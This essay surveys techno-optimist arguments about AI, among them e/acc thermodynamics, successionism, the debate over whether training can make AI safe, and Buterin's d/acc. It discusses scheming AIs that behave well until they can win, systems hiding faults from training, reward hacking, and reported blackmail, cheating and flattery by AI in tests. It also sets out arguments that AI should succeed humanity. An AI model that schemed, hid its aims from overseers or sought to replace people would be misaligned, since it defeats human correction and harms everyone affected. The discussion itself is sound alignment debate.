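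Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, has since disputed the usual reading of the copying result. That reading says making one copy produces entropy of at least ln(*g*/δ), where *g* is the rate at which each replicator makes copies and δ is the rate at which each reverts to its original ingredients. Kolchinsky extended the formula to a population of *n* replicators, and the minimum became ln(*g*/δ) + ln *n*. This minimum grows without limit as *n* does, but the entropy produced by building one replicator is finite, so no real replicator can have both rates fixed. He also shows that no universal law connects dissipation with growth and decay when replicators decay into waste, as organisms do, rather than back into their food.

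More dissipation does not always make living things work better. In *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, Baiesi and Maes (2017) modelled kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells. As they raised the concentration of its fuel from 1 to 10 millimolar, its efficiency peaked at about 3.5 and then fell, even though it kept dissipating more energy. *The evolution of complexity and the transition to biochemical life* (2024) adds that entropy production need not track the complexity or probability of a steady state.

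Some researchers defend a principle close to e/acc's. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) argues that systems evolve towards the greatest possible rate of entropy production. It cites calculations by Paltridge, who assumed this was true of the Earth's atmosphere and roughly reproduced its temperatures. His result is evidence about atmospheres, but the paper also reports that versions of the principle differ on whether the maximum is local or global, and that precise measurements are lacking.

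The claim is weakest at the scale e/acc cares about most. England's equations describe a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings and receives energy from outside. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* notes that the universe as a whole has no known outside source of energy. Even among planets, high dissipation doesn't reliably indicate life, since Mercury absorbs and re-radiates roughly as much sunlight as the Earth does and is lifeless. And if the universe did favour entropy, it would favour black holes, which hold far more of it than stars and living things do. If a civilisation used the entire energy output of the Milky Way but prevented two modest-sized black holes from merging, it would avert more entropy than it could produce in many billions of years.

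England's work may help explain how some structures come to absorb energy well, but it does not predict that civilisations will grow, let alone that intelligence will fill the galaxy. Even Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), which is warmly sympathetic to the movement, suggests that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics.

### Whether an "ought" follows

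Even if the physics were right, the argument would still be open to David Hume's objection that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without a value judgement. For most of history, a large share of all children died of natural causes, and nobody thinks doctors were wrong to intervene. One reader replied to Verdon and bayeslord with the example of a doctor who refuses to treat your mother's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil.

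The appeal to the will of the universe is also self-defeating. If thermodynamics guarantees the growth of intelligence, nobody needs to campaign for it. If people can slow that growth, as e/acc supporters fear they will, thermodynamics doesn't settle whether they should, and we have to decide on other grounds.

A defender could answer that values evolve too, and that cultures which prize growth will outlast those which don't. This forecast may be correct, but a culture's survival doesn't show that its values are right. Conquering empires, for example, have often outlasted gentler neighbours.

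E/acc could base its moral argument on the premise that more consciousness and intelligence would be good, and many people would accept some version of that. But the thermodynamics would then add nothing to the argument. The founding text also changes its measure of success. Near the start, the favoured futures turn free energy into "more entropy"; later they turn it into "utility". These are different things, since a forest fire produces a lot of entropy and very little utility. Prosperous societies do use a lot of energy, but they value what the energy does for them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Verdon's own company aims to build the world's most efficient computers, a goal that makes more sense if the aim is computation than if it is heat.

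### Whether markets will select AI that serves people

To support their case for markets, Verdon and bayeslord cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. They conclude that society should encourage many experiments and avoid directing them from above. This is a reasonable argument, close to the one Andreessen takes from Hayek, and it doesn't need thermodynamics. But fitness in Fisher's sense means leaving descendants, and the nearest equivalent for a company is growth, which is not the same as doing good. Mother Jones reports that Verdon has called giving to charity a waste because a charity is not a "self-sustaining/growing organism like a corporation". By that standard, the campaign against smallpox failed because it ended after eradicating the disease.

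E/acc supporters often make the more practical argument that competition will produce AI that serves people. Customers want systems that do as they ask. A coding assistant that deletes its users' files will lose those users to a rival, so companies have a strong commercial reason to work on alignment. Bayeslord has described such work as valuable "reliability engineering".

This is probably true of faults that buyers themselves notice and suffer from, but it is less true of faults that stay hidden until a system has a great deal of power. It also assumes that the buyers are people.

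Markets serve whoever has money to spend, and most people have money because they work or own things. If AI systems came to do nearly all the work and also ran the companies, more and more sales would go from one AI-run company to another, and suppliers would prosper by meeting the purchasing software's criteria. Human shareholders might still legally own everything, but they would receive the profits only if AI managers honoured the claims of owners who no longer understood the business, and if governments were strong enough to make them do so. If AI systems could own property themselves, people would lose even the control that ownership gave them.

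The founders of effective accelerationism hold that capitalism assigns resources to whatever is useful to civilisation as a whole. This theory gives no assurance that AI won't replace humanity. Horses were useful to the economy until engines replaced them, and then the number of working horses collapsed.

### The case for successionism

Successionists would not necessarily regard this as a bad outcome. Their case begins with a moral claim that many of their critics share, that a mind matters whatever material it runs on. If a machine could suffer, being made of silicon would not make its suffering any less bad. According to Vox, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for resisting a future in which digital minds take over.

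Dan Faggella, who organised a symposium in New York in September 2025 on creating a "Worthy Successor" to humanity, compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. On this view, machines could create more consciousness by spreading it to other stars, where human bodies would struggle to survive, and their experiences might be better than any of ours. Faggella asks why, if consciousness is what matters, humans should have to remain the ones who carry it.

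Successionists also argue from evolution. Verdon and bayeslord write that human civilisation would never have existed if every species among our ancestors had feared the next branch of the evolutionary tree. Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), thinks succession is inevitable as well. He argues that humanity has no single authority able to stop the research, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will in time gain the most power. He suggests we could think of these AIs as our offspring and be proud of them.

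### The replies

The claim about minds seems right, but it does not support replacement. If a conscious machine and a person matter equally, nobody may dispose of one to make room for the other. Faggella's torch argument gives a reason to build such machines and perhaps to send them to the stars. To justify human extinction, he must also assume that only the total amount of value counts, so that enough bliss elsewhere makes up for our disappearance. Few people accept this about humans. For example, we would not let a large, happy family kill a smaller, less happy one for its house.

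Vox objects that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This explains why people are entitled to want humanity to continue without first proving that it is cosmically superior, just as parents don't have to show that their children are better than the neighbours' to care about them. It doesn't refute successionism, because things would also have value to conscious machines.

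The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks, because our ancestors' own descendants gradually became us, rather than a rival they had built wiping them out. *Why I am not a successionist* imagines chimps who raise llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The llamas would succeed the chimps, but the chimps would hardly have evolved into them. The same writer accepts a much more modest position, that a worthy AI successor would be worth building if human extinction were nearly certain anyway.

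Sutton's argument has Hume's problem again, since an inevitable event can still be a disaster. His first premise is also doubtful, because countries have discouraged human cloning without a world government. However, AI offers far larger profits and would be harder to restrain.

Another objection is the lack of consent, since several billion people would lose their future under a plan that they have never heard of and that most would reject. When Brad Carson, a former congressman, told Faggella's symposium that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella replied that this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". A voluntary version, in which people chose over generations to merge with machines or to have no children, would avoid much of this objection, but one biologist at the symposium expected only a select group to make the transition.

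Finally, the successors might not be conscious. There is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, and if the machines feel nothing, replacing humanity with them would not preserve consciousness. Verdon and bayeslord dismiss this worry by arguing that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, but they offer no evidence. Consciousness may have been the easiest way for evolution to produce intelligence in animals, but engineers might well find another. A researcher from a major AI company told Vox that he could accept human extinction because AI systems have learned from human text, so the human spirit would live on in them. But a library also preserves human text without being conscious.

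Conscious successors might still be cruel, or care about nothing we would recognise as worthwhile. Anyone who wants a *worthy* successor therefore has to know how to give an AI system the character they intend and how to check that they have succeeded. This is the alignment problem, and successionists have as much reason as anyone else to want it solved before an irreversible handover.

### Who accepts succession, and e/acc in 2026

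Verdon goes furthest among e/acc's founders. The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and name him among those who consider themselves post-humanists. Vox takes him to favour building advanced AI "even at the expense of humanity". The founding text is less explicit, saying that consciousness must move to non-biological material to reach the stars, a condition that people who copied their minds into computers would meet. According to The New Atlantis, both founders have repeatedly said that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare. Tan's talk of human abundance implies that humans will be there to enjoy it. Verdon describes e/acc as a framework that others may adapt, so the label alone doesn't show which future a person hopes for.

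By 2026 successionism had an audience well beyond e/acc. Guests at Faggella's invitation-only event included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help to shape American AI policy. Vox concludes that the view is no longer fringe, though the guest list can't show how many people hold it, and some guests preferred to enhance humanity rather than replace it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the idea appeals to people who build AI because it eases their conscience, which is a separate question from whether it is true. E/acc still has powerful supporters, including Tan, who invested in Verdon's company. Prominent people in the industry still disagree about whether humans should stay in control, which a guest in a 2026 interview introduced by Qureshi considers an obstacle to any safety policy.

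## The technical case that AI can be trained to be safe

People need a way to align AI whether they want it as a tool or as a successor, and some techno-optimists argue that developers already have most of what they need to do this. They draw on how training works to dispute the premise that it may not give systems the goals their makers intended.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine learning researchers, argued that AI can be trained to be safe in *AI is easy to control* (Belrose and Pope, 2023). They attacked a leading argument for pessimism in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024). The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work throughout the economy, replied to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They complain that the book offers parables instead of evidence.

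### What developers can do to a network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Belrose and Pope start from the fact that developers can read and change every weight, which nobody can do to the connections in a brain. Parents have to rely on examples, rewards and punishments, and a child may do the opposite of what they ask just to be rebellious, yet most children grow into reasonably decent adults. Belrose and Pope think that people with full access to a mind should do much better than parents can. Steven Byrnes (2023) quotes their comparison in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*.

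Gradient descent makes access to a system's weights useful, because it calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the system's error, and adjusts the weight accordingly. Belrose and Pope argue that a secret plan would be hard to keep during training, because gradient descent would tend to repurpose the circuitry that held the plan for something useful. Developers also control everything the system sees, and they can run the same test thousands of times on a system that remembers none of the earlier runs. Each controllable generation of AI could then help to control the next. Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent, "a tail risk worth considering".

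Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, replied that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on in them. Byrnes gives the example that it might take decades of work to explain why a language model reliably answers "apple" to some question and not "banana", whereas an aeroplane's designers can probably find out quickly why it tends to pitch left in thin air. Soares also worries because he expects research on the insides of networks to show people how to make AI more capable before it shows them how to align it.

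Pope replied in the discussion under Soares's notes that Soares had missed the point. The advantage he and Belrose meant was that gradient descent controls a system better than outside rewards and punishments do, whether or not anyone understands the system. He is right that control and understanding are different, since people bred tame dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

But gradient descent reduces only the error measured in the situations that come up in training. If a plan never affects the score in those situations, the main pressure against it is competition for circuitry, which may be weak in a network with spare capacity. Byrnes points out that a person can keep a secret desire for years, despite everything they learn in that time. He suspects this is because brains revise desires by a cruder method than gradient descent, so the example shows that some learners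 can keep secrets but not that a network trained by gradient descent can.

A flawed score is a more serious problem. When people rate a system's answers, training favours answers that look good to them, including bad answers whose faults they can't detect. If raters check only whether software runs, for example, training will reward a program with hidden faults as much as one with none, and perhaps more if the faultless program takes longer to write. A more capable system will find more ways to score well without doing good work. Full access to the weights doesn't help with this, because more precise training fits the system more closely to the score, including any errors in the score.

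### Learning what people value

Developers first train a language model to predict text that people wrote, then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. Because human values appear throughout the training text, Belrose and Pope expect models to learn them early and easily, without a programmer having to define goodness.

Soares accepts that AI will work out what people want, which he says nobody ever disputed, but he doubts that it will care. A con artist may understand a widow's hopes better than her children do and still not care whether they come true.

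Pope replied that he and Belrose had never confused learning human values with using them to make decisions. They had claimed that both are easy for a network, so as networks grow more capable, training should produce an aligned one before one able to destroy civilisation.

For language models, the gap between knowing and caring may be smaller than Soares suggests. Byrnes, who is no optimist, notes that after its first stage of training, a model outputs the text it predicts. If it predicts a kind answer, it gives one, with no separate step of deciding whether to. However, the training text also teaches it how cruel and dishonest people talk. Developers then train models further by rewarding success at long tasks, and the more they do this, the less the models imitate people.

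Soares has a stranger worry, about an AI trained to think as the mathematician John von Neumann would have thought in a great many situations. The AI might one day reason, as von Neumann would have in its place, that it thinks far too fast to be human and had better find out what it really wants before helping the creatures who made it. Von Neumann's habits of thought would then lead it to act differently from him because its motives were different. This is a coherent possibility, but it assumes that training would copy the thoughts without the motives, which Belrose and Pope deny.

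Byrnes also objects to the comparison with children. He thinks most people turn out kind more because of evolution than because of their parents. Children are born with drives to fit in and to care about others, and upbringing works because of those drives. He guesses that the important ones would fill a few hundred lines of code, which nobody knows how to write. If he is right, the success of ordinary parents is weak evidence about how a mind without such drives would turn out. This objection weakens Belrose and Pope's analogy but not the evidence they draw from language models.

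### Whether bad goals outnumber good ones

Pessimists often argue that there are far more ways for training to go wrong than to go right. Belrose and Pope take their target from a later report by Carlsmith, *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is a system that behaves well in training because doing so will help it to pursue some other goal later. The argument, in the form they attack, runs:

1. A system that behaves well for honest reasons needs fairly specific goals.
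2. A schemer could have almost any goal, because almost any goal gives it a reason to behave well until training is over.
3. So there are many more possible schemers than honest systems, and training will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. Suppose we train a network to add single digits. There are 100 possible problems, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and 19 possible answers, from 0 to 18. The network learns 50 of the problems perfectly. It could give any answers to the other 50, so 19<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>64</sup>, complete answer tables fit the training. Only one of those tables is addition. If training picked one of them at random, the network would almost certainly overfit, meaning it would memorise its 50 examples and learn nothing about adding.

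Real networks mostly don't overfit in this way. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment on four-digit addition in which Caballero and colleagues trained networks on only 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of answer tables that fit those 992 has more than 430 million digits, yet the networks learned to solve problems they had never seen. With suitable settings, larger networks generally do better, even though they can represent more wrong tables and so, by the same reasoning, should overfit more.

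Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that training can reach bad networks, which fit their training data but fail on new examples. They rewarded a network for failing on examples outside its training set, and got networks that were nearly perfect in training but scored below 53 per cent on new examples, where guessing would score 50. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 98.5 per cent. Many of the bad networks had weights quite close to those of the good one, but ordinary gradient descent did not end at them.

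Belrose and Pope say the mistake lies in the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat all possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. We draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then a random straight line across the circle. How likely is the part of the line inside the circle to be longer than a side of the triangle?

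| How we choose the line | Probability that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Pick two random points on the edge and join them | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a radius and cross the radius there at a right angle | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the line's midpoint | 1/4 |

Each method treats something different as equally likely, so the methods give different answers. The question has no answer until someone specifies how the line is chosen. Similarly, nobody can say how likely training is to produce a schemer without knowing how training selects among possible models.

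Defenders of the counting argument accept part of this. In the discussion under the counting essay, some reply that we should count settings of the weights instead of answer tables. A simple rule such as addition leaves many weights free to vary without changing the answers, so far more settings produce it than produce any particular jumble of answers. If we count this way, we should expect networks to generalise, and they do. But the argument then depends on whether scheming is simple, and we can't determine that by counting alone.

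One commenter argues that scheming might be simpler for a network to learn than memorising its training examples. Memorising requires a separate entry for every example, while a schemer needs only a goal, which could be very simple, and enough intelligence to see that good behaviour serves that goal for now. Every goal would produce the same good answers in training, so nobody could tell from the answers which goal the system had. The same commenter doubts that this describes present language models well, because scheming requires a system that understands its own training and plans beyond it.

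Another commenter raises an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that gives some support to each side. They trained a system on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to go right and ignore the coin, so training produced the wrong goal, though a natural one. But when the coin appeared elsewhere in just a couple of per cent of the training games, the system learned to go for the coin. If the result depended on the number of possible wrong goals, such a small change could hardly have helped, because countless strange goals would still have fitted all the games.

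Belrose and Pope go further and doubt that an AI system has a definite hidden goal. They borrow an example that the philosopher Jerry Fodor used against Darwinism. A frog snaps at flies, but in its pond flies are also small black dots, so it could be aiming at either. Belrose and Pope think there is no precise answer to which one it aims at, and that frogs could evolve without one because they only had to behave properly in the situations they were likely to meet. This is reasonable for frogs in ponds, but a frog in a laboratory will also snap at a moving black dot that isn't food. Pessimists worry about AI systems in situations unlike any in their training, such as having real power for the first time, and there it could matter a great deal which description of the goal fits.

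Belrose and Pope have refuted the argument that schemers are likely merely because there are many possible ones. Carlsmith told them that he prefers a looser version, in which there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this is "not especially principled". They reply that people once had the same hunch about overfitting and were wrong. They were, but the hunch was reasonable before anyone had the results, and its failure doesn't show that training avoids schemers too. To show that, Belrose and Pope would need evidence that whatever makes networks generalise also works against scheming. They offer some, noting for example that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly on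 a subtle sign that it could get away with something. This is suggestive, but it is weak support for their conclusion that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

### Evolution as a guide to training

Barnett and colleagues reject Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of training with evolution. They accept that evolution and gradient descent both improve a score by repeated small adjustments, but see little further likeness. Evolution can alter only the genome, which contains far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent alters the network itself. They compare evolution to an engineer who can adjust a training program but not the network it trains. Such an engineer should expect surprises, but those surprises are weak evidence about what happens when someone trains the network directly.

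They think learning within a human lifetime is a better comparison. In that case, they write, "You do get what you train for." For example, a child raised in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to agree.

A reader of Barnett and colleagues objects that developers work much more like a genome than this implies. Developers write a formula for the error and a rule for updating the weights, both short enough to fit into DNA. A computer then applies the rule to adjust the billions of weights, which nobody sets by hand. Developers often choose the formula itself by trial and error.

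The objection is correct about the code but leaves out the data. Developers choose the training text and tasks, observe how the network behaves, and retrain the same network if they don't like the results. Evolution had no comparable way to choose what a person learns or to retrain that person based on their behavior. Developers therefore have finer control than evolution had, though less than the phrase "access to every weight" suggests.

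Human upbringing doesn't give parents or societies perfect control either. S.K., a pseudonymous critic who annotated the essay line by line, notes that societies which condemn sex outside marriage have never managed to stop it. The evolved desire for sex overrides the teaching. An AI system has no evolved desires, which might make it easier to teach than a child, but it also lacks the inherited sympathy that Byrnes thinks is the main reason upbringing works.

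Evolution selected for one thing and produced minds that want other things, so it shows that such an outcome is possible. Pope went too far when he once compared drawing conclusions about machine learning from evolution to drawing conclusions about cheesy humour from dairy products. But evolution gives no reason to call the outcome nearly certain under a different process, as Yudkowsky and Soares do when they write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

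### Human faults and alien ones

Yudkowsky and Soares also list cases of AI systems behaving badly, including blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks, gross flattery and antisemitic outbursts, which they attribute to "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that none of this behaviour is alien, because people also blackmail, cheat, flatter and express antisemitism. They say it is also rare in AI systems, as it is among people. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent, and ask why superintelligent AI would be any worse than those humans if its morals were much like ours.

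The faults' resemblance to human ones proves little about their cause, because a system that learned to speak and act from human text will misbehave in human ways whatever the cause. S.K. also mentions a fixation on spirals that several language models have shown and that is hard to find among people.

Even an AI with human drives could be dangerous. Another reader of Barnett and colleagues points out that a single superintelligent human would be dangerous simply because that person would want things the rest of us don't. The comparison with ordinary people is reassuring only if power stays as widely spread as it is among them. Barnett and colleagues could reasonably expect that it will, with many AI systems checking one another as people and companies do now. But that is a claim about competition and politics, which research on training can't establish.

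They make a better point when they argue that we shouldn't suspect a friendly AI system of plotting without evidence. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone, but most of us still eat them because we have no evidence of a plot.

But we trust the colleague partly because we know a great deal about people, almost none of whom want to poison an office. We don't have that long experience with AI systems. A job applicant may be a closer comparison. He is charming at the interview and probably pleasant in general, but he knows he is being judged, so an employer learns less from his charm than from meeting him by chance. Developers have repeatedly trained AI systems to be friendly, so the systems would seem friendly whether or not they really were. Their behavior is still some evidence of real friendliness, because millions of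 people use them every day and a system that was only acting might slip.

### Correcting mistakes as they appear

Cars and aeroplanes became safe because engineers built them, watched them fail, and changed the design. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to follow the same course. They note that OpenAI's models became far more obedient to their users from GPT-1 to GPT-5, although nobody discovered a general solution to alignment. The company released the models, saw what went wrong, and fixed it.

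Yudkowsky and Soares think trial and error will stop working once a system is powerful enough to defeat humanity, so developers get only "one try" at aligning it. Soares points to Newton's mechanics, which had passed an immense number of tests and still failed at very high energies. Physicists could learn from that failure and improve the theory, but if a first theory of how artificial minds behave fails on a superintelligence, there may be nobody left to revise it.

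Barnett and colleagues, like Kraus, doubt that the line between weak and strong systems is so sharp. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone simply to switch off, but it can't take over the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through the same middle ground, strong enough to resist control in some circumstances but too weak to win, and that people will see and correct problems during that time. They make the same argument about breeding or engineering smarter humans over many generations, which nobody would describe as a single try.

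This is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to become all-powerful overnight. It doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who say in an appendix that a slow rise wouldn't help. They imagine people enslaving young dragons, which will one day act together and roast their owners, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether growing slowly would make them safer. That is true, but the argument doesn't depend on dragons. An AI with bad intentions and good judgement would wait until it could win, and its behaviour until then would contain no failures for anyone to correct.

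The optimists' stronger reply is that developers would get no warning only if every system in the middle ground could hide its intentions well and was willing to wait. The first systems to try to hide their intentions would probably do it clumsily, which would alert developers to the problem. It is less certain that developers would fix the cause. Training a system not to show a fault may remove the fault or may only teach the system to hide it better, and both produce the same improvement in tests. The argument from iteration depends on telling these apart, which is why Soares's point about understanding what goes on inside the system matters here.

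If AI systems come to do most AI research, successive generations might be only months apart, and developers would have to check each one before it built the next. An aircraft maker, by contrast, has years to investigate a crash.

### Designing the goals in

Yann LeCun also thinks that engineers can make AI safe, but he doesn't expect them to do it with language models, which he thinks cannot lead to human-level intelligence. In his proposed design, one part predicts what would follow from each possible action, and another assigns penalties to each predicted outcome. The system searches for the actions with the lowest total penalty and carries them out. Some of the penalties represent its task. Others are guardrails, which heavily penalise outcomes such as injuring somebody, and engineers would fix these in place so that learning couldn't change them. The system could act only by minimising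 the total penalty. LeCun compares the guardrails to animals' instincts, and expects engineers to improve them by trial and error, as they did with jet engines.

This approach is appealing because engineers choose the objectives instead of hoping that training produces them. It should work well for simple dangers. For example, a robot arm can have a speed limit when a person stands nearby. But no one has a formula for deceiving people or gaining too much power, so it is unclear how an engineer would write a guardrail against either. The likely solution for deception is to train a network to recognise it, and the guardrail would be only as good as that network's judgement.

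Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it searched through enough plans, it would find one that told the staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. The example supports their argument that a system with an internal objective needn't become a cunning schemer. But it also shows that a hard search can find the plan that the classifier misjudges most. The same thing could go wrong in LeCun's design, which depends on searching hard for actions that minimize partly learned costs.

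LeCun can't simply rely on evidence from language models. Byrnes makes the same objection to all of "AI is easy to control". Byrnes expects powerful AI to resemble a brain, with a model of the world, its own desires and the ability to keep learning as it works. He says that using language models to predict how such a system would behave is like using one algorithm to predict the properties of an unrelated one. If a system keeps learning after it is tested, the results may no longer describe it. It would help if developers let the system learn in many different settings and retested it in each, but in use it may still encounter situations that no test covered.

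### Whether people would use a safe method

Byrnes would think an AI takeover likely even if all the optimists' technical claims were true, because an easy way to make AI safe doesn't help if people don't use it. Someone who badly wants to win a war or get rich may build an AI that pursues the same goal just as hard. Others may feel that it is wrong to create only servants, may trust a safeguard that doesn't work, or may want AI to take humanity's place. In 2023, people gave a language model the task of destroying the world to see what it would do.

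Even complete success on alignment wouldn't by itself bring the risk down to 1 per cent. One would also have to show that well-behaved AI systems and the people who use them could contain the badly behaved ones. Byrnes is pessimistic about that but says reasonable people can disagree. He seems too confident that careful thought rules out a figure as low as 1 per cent, given how much he concedes is uncertain.

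### What would count as disproof

Barnett and colleagues' most serious criticism is that nothing could refute Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about AI for years without foreseeing language models, or that such capable systems would be so easy to make friendly. When this happened, they said it had been consistent with their theory all along. Barnett and colleagues want a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, so that we could test it before a murderous superintelligence exists.

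In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Soares said that the argument is a matter of logic and predicts trouble only from very capable systems. He compared present AI systems to squirrels, which breed well and have never invented birth control. Nobody expected squirrels to invent it, so the fact that they haven't is no evidence about what they would do if they became much cleverer. This position is consistent, but it means that good behaviour by today's systems can hardly ever count as evidence against his view.

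It also fits badly with the list of misbehaviour in the appendix to his book, which he and Yudkowsky do offer as evidence. If misbehaviour is evidence that alignment is hard, its absence must be evidence against that, though the two can differ in strength. Suppose cheating by AI systems is 90 per cent likely if alignment is hard and 60 per cent likely if it is easy. Seeing some cheating then multiplies the odds that alignment is hard by one and a half, while seeing none after a proper search divides those odds by four.

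They also can't take much credit for predicting that AI systems would cheat. A reader of Barnett and colleagues found the problem in a paper from 1998, two years before Yudkowsky founded his institute. The researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Such cases are hard to count as evidence for either side, because the cyclist did exactly what the reward encouraged, as Barnett and colleagues would expect, but not what its designers wanted.

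Soares says that access to the weights is a reason for hope, but that slow progress in understanding what they mean undermines it. If researchers learned to read a network's motives reliably, well before AI became much more capable, he would lose one of his main grounds for pessimism. Byrnes says more explicitly that many of the optimists' claims would seem plausible to him if the most powerful AI turned out to be trained much like the language models of 2023, and that everyone will eventually find out whether it is.

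The optimists' claims can be refuted too, sometimes more easily than their tone suggests. Barnett and colleagues dismiss hidden motives because there is "no specific evidence" of them, so clear evidence that a system hid its aims without being steered to do so ought to change their minds. They don't say how much evidence would be enough, and if they could call any bad behaviour human, their own theory would be as hard to refute as the one they attack. Belrose and Pope make a prediction that researchers can check, that an AI system's apparent goals will follow the patterns in its training data. Their estimate of a 0.1 per cent chance of spontaneous scheming is even easier to test. An observation a hundred times more likely if scheming does arise than if it doesn't would raise that estimate to about 9 per cent, and a second, independent observation of the same strength would raise it to about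 91 per cent.

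## Techno-optimists who take the risk seriously

Some techno-optimists accept that AI could end humanity and are no less hopeful about technology. These views are compatible because anyone who expects AI to cure most diseases must think it will be very powerful, and a very powerful system can also do great harm. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, defended such a position in *My techno-optimism* (2023), published a month after Andreessen's manifesto.

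### Which technologies to speed up

Buterin begins much as Andreessen does. His chart of life expectancy over the past century shows drops during the two world wars and the Great Leap Forward, but the gains from food, sanitation and medicine are much larger. He concludes that delaying technology by even a decade would do great harm, and arguments for slowing it make him uneasy.

He disagrees with Andreessen about where the good results come from. New technology often repairs the damage that older technology did, but in his view only when people set out to make that happen. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap after decades of worry about the climate led governments and companies to fund research. He doesn't think people pursuing only profit would have chosen those directions.

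He also thinks AI is unlike earlier inventions because it is "a new type of mind" that might overtake ours. If so, humans surpassing monkeys is a better precedent than the printing press. He expects a nuclear war or an engineered plague to leave survivors somewhere, but thinks a hostile superintelligence might leave none.

Buterin worries even about obedient machines. An adult who was legally the slave of an eight-year-old could probably talk the child into signing a paper granting freedom, and Buterin doubts that people could command far cleverer machines for much longer than the child could command the adult. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, replies that people still run chess even though computers play it vastly better. This is only mildly reassuring, since tournaments can ban computers, while an army that refused to use a better AI strategist might lose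 to one that did. Buterin's long-term hope is that people will merge with AI, first through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps eventually by copying their minds into computers.

In the meantime, Buterin wants people to choose which technologies to speed up. He calls this programme d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. It adapts an older idea from effective altruism, differential technology development, which means developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Buterin adds that protection shouldn't depend on giving more power to a central authority. He thinks defence and decentralisation support each other. Switzerland's mountains, for example, make it hard to invade, which helped it leave much power with its cantons. Where attack is easy, people look for a strong protector, who may then threaten them.

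### Four kinds of defence

Buterin's biological defences include far-ultraviolet lamps, which disinfect the air in occupied rooms. They work against germs that nobody has identified yet and don't require anyone to obey an order. For physical defence, he values sturdy infrastructure above anti-missile systems because he expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. One of his examples is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected after the Russian invasion.

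Buterin separates cyber defence from information defence by asking whether reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is. They would agree about a thief who breaks into a bank account, so stopping the thief is cyber defence. A useful tool for cyber defence is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving one fact without revealing others. You could prove to a website that you are a citizen of some country without revealing which one of its citizens you are, so the site could keep out fake accounts without collecting names. People often disagree about who is spreading falsehoods, so information defence needs another method. Buterin admires Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

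All of these would be worth having even if fears about AI proved baseless. But Buterin admitted that they did not yet deal with superintelligence.

### When there may be too little time

People concerned about AI risk told Buterin that his plan would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but that if superintelligence might arrive in about six, somebody also had to slow down the dangerous work. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) called this the most compelling objection he had received and offered two policies in reply.

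The first is legal liability. Someone harmed by an AI system could sue its user, or the company that supplied or built the system if the user couldn't pay. Buterin also suggests suing the owners of any equipment that an AI system hijacks to cause a catastrophe. A laboratory would then have a selfish reason to secure its machines against hackers, because leaving them open could ruin it. He concedes that this does nothing about armies, which he considers the most likely source of disaster.

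If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Every industrial AI chip would stop working unless it received a signature each week from each of three international bodies. The same signatures would work on every chip, so no government could keep its own machines running while others were shut down. Consumer devices would be exempt.

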